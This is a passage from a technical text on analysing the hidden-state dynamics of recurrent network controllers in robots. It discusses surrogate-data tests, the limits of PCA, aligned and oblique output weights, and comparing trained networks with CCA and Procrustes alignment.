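Another test is to compare the real recording with surrogate data. As Keji Li explains in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked how much structure to expect from three simpler features: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and the correlations between neurons. Their method generates random data sets that share such features. The researcher runs the same analysis on the random data sets and the real recording, then checks whether the recording stands out.

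The rotation in Chen and colleagues' arm passed this test. However, the surrogates don't preserve when each unit peaks, so a plain sequence of peaks might pass too. The result therefore doesn't answer the main objection of Lebedev and colleagues. They recommend plotting every unit's activity over time, sorted by peak time, which would show whether the arm's controller has such a sequence.

In a robot, the researcher can also test what produces the sequence, which would be more useful than another measure of how round the path is. One way is to hold the sensor readings constant halfway through a reach and let the network keep running. If the units still peak in their usual order, the network's own connections can continue the sequence. If the activity quickly settles, the changing readings probably drove the sequence.

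### Loops from the body

When a robot's gait is periodic, the hidden states trace a loop in the projection even if the network has no memory, because they are then a fixed function of sensor readings that repeat. One check is to run PCA on the sensor readings and see whether they form the same loop, but this can overstate the network's role.

Suppose a leg joint swings back and forth once every 25 steps, and the network receives only its angle $x_t$. Unit A copies the angle. Unit B keeps a running average:

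$$h_{B,t} = 0.9\,h_{B,t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

Unit B swings only 39% as far as the angle and lags behind it by 60 degrees of the cycle, or about four steps. The readings move along a line, but the two hidden units trace an ellipse. A researcher who compared only these two plots might conclude that the network generates a rhythm, when it only smooths its input.

A fairer comparison uses recent readings as well as the current ones. The researcher can join the last 10 or 20 readings into one long list for each step and run PCA on those lists. An untrained recurrent network given the same recorded readings is another baseline, because it also has some memory but has learned nothing about the task. If PCA on its hidden states shows the same loop, training did not create the loop.

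A feedforward controller trained on the same task answers a different question, namely whether the robot needs memory to produce that pattern at all.

For a walking robot, subtracting the average gait also helps. The researcher averages the hidden states at each phase of the stride, subtracts the average for that phase from each recorded state, and analyses what remains. If the average stride accounts for 95% of the variance, any response to a slope, a stumble or a new command must be in the other 5%, where the original plot would hardly show it. But the subtraction also removes any rhythm the network produces itself, so it is useful for studying how the controller departs from its gait, not for explaining the gait.

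### What the plot leaves out

PCA depends only on the covariance matrix, so recordings with the same covariance have the same components even if their shapes are different. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points: a single oval cloud, a combination of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. PCA finds two dimensions in the dinosaur, although all its points lie along a single curved line.

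The components with the most variance may also have little effect on the motors, as in the earlier three-unit example. Whether this happens in a trained network depends partly on the size of its output weights. Suppose the hidden state varies along one main direction with a standard deviation of 10, and the motor command needs a standard deviation of 1. If the vector of output weights has a length of 0.1, it must point along the main direction to produce a strong enough command. If its length is 1, pointing that way would make the command ten times too strong, so it must point about 84 degrees away from the main direction, nearly at right angles to it.

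In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) call these two arrangements aligned and oblique. They found that training can lead to either one, depending partly on the size of the output weights before training. Two controllers could learn the same task equally well but give very different plots because of this initial setting, which the researcher may have hardly thought about. The first components would resemble the motor commands in the aligned controller, but might not in the oblique one.

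A researcher with the weights can measure this. Because the scores on different components are uncorrelated, the variance of one motor command, before the output function acts, is the sum of a contribution from each component. The share due to component $k$ is

$$\text{command share}_k = \frac{\lambda_k (V v_k)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j (V v_j)^2}$$

where $V$ is the row of output weights for that command. Reporting this share beside the explained variance would show at once whether a plot covers the activity that sets the current command. It doesn't cover delayed effects, which may be why some patterns in Chen and colleagues' arm mattered without being strongly aligned with the output.

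Variables that a network uses equally can still differ in variance. Suppose a network stores the direction of a light with a standard deviation of 3 and the presence of a wall with a standard deviation of 1. If the next layer weights the wall signal three times as heavily, both have the same influence on behaviour, but the light accounts for 90% of their combined variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features that mattered equally to the task tended to represent simpler features, and those they learned first, more strongly than the others. Researchers should therefore compare the importance of two variables by removing each one and measuring the effect on behaviour, rather than by comparing their shares of the variance.

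Large variation unrelated to the robot's goal can also hide a clear difference between goals. Suppose the robot's stride gives components 1 and 2 a variance of 10 each, whatever the goal. In ten other directions, the variance within each goal is 1, and switching goals moves the average hidden state by 1 in each direction. The two goals look the same on a plot of components 1 and 2. But if the variation is Gaussian, a classifier that combines the ten other directions can identify the goal from a single hidden state 94% of the time. PCA would put this difference in component 3, which has only 10.8% of the total variance.

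A network may distinguish two situations even if their clouds overlap in the projection. A linear classifier on the full hidden state is a better test, but it can find a distinction that isn't there. In a network of 128 units, it can almost always separate up to 129 states, even with random labels. The researcher therefore has to test the classifier on runs that weren't used to train it.

Humphries contrasts a weak principle, that reducing the dimensions of neural data is just a convenient way to describe the data, with a strong one, that the circuit computes using those few dimensions. He shows that innocuous-looking choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true. A robot researcher can guard against this by fixing the scaling, the number of components and the time window before looking at the plot, and then reporting how the result changes under other settings.

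### Comparing trained networks

A pattern that passes all these tests may still appear in only one network. To check, researchers train several networks from different random weights and compare them. They can't compare them unit by unit, because the role of unit 5 in one network may be filled by unit 90 in another, or spread over many units.

Two common methods look for a match between whole state spaces. Record both networks in the same $T$ situations and put the centred hidden states in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per situation. Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one set of states to fit the other:

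$$\min_Q \lVert X - YQ \rVert^2, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction $p$ in one space and a direction $q$ in the other that maximize the correlation between the scores $Xp$ and $Yq$. It then looks for further pairs of directions whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The methods can disagree because Procrustes preserves distances within each network and CCA does not. Suppose one network's states trace a circle and the other's trace an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. CCA gives a correlation of 1 for both pairs of directions. Procrustes, after scaling both paths to the same total variance, gives a similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical shapes. CCA is more suitable for checking whether the networks carry the same information, and Procrustes for checking whether their plots would look alike.

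Both methods can also find a match between unrelated networks. Two independent random walks of the same length have nearly the same leading scores over time, since both follow the cosines described above, so CCA would give almost perfect agreement after reduction to a few components. Even without reduction, CCA can reach a correlation of 1 when each network has 128 units and there are only 100 time steps, because it has more weights to adjust than data points to fit. The researcher should find the alignment on some runs and measure the match on others with different goals or starting points. Comparing untrained networks that receive the same inputs shows how much agreement comes from the inputs alone.

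*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared thousands of networks of several designs on tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of their hidden states could differ greatly between designs, so measures such as CCA sometimes classed networks as different when they worked in much the same way. But the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same. Comparing fixed points may therefore reveal a mechanism that two networks share even when their plots look different.

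More recent evidence also points to shared structure, at least at a coarse level. The loops that Li and colleagues found and the rotations that Chen and colleagues found in their arm controller each appeared in more than one trained network. Li and colleagues relate their result to earlier research that found similar patterns of neural activity in different animals performing the same task. But loops and rotations are broad categories, and two networks can share one while storing different information along it.

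Fixed points can differ too, as they did between Rush and colleagues' two walking controllers. There was only one network of each kind, so we can't tell how much of that difference came from training and how much from chance.

The number of networks studied limits any general claim. If nine out of nine networks show a pattern, as many as 28% of networks trained in the same way could still lack it, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to that training method. Carbot's networks, for instance, mostly drove differently depending on whether they were trained by back-propagation or a genetic algorithm.
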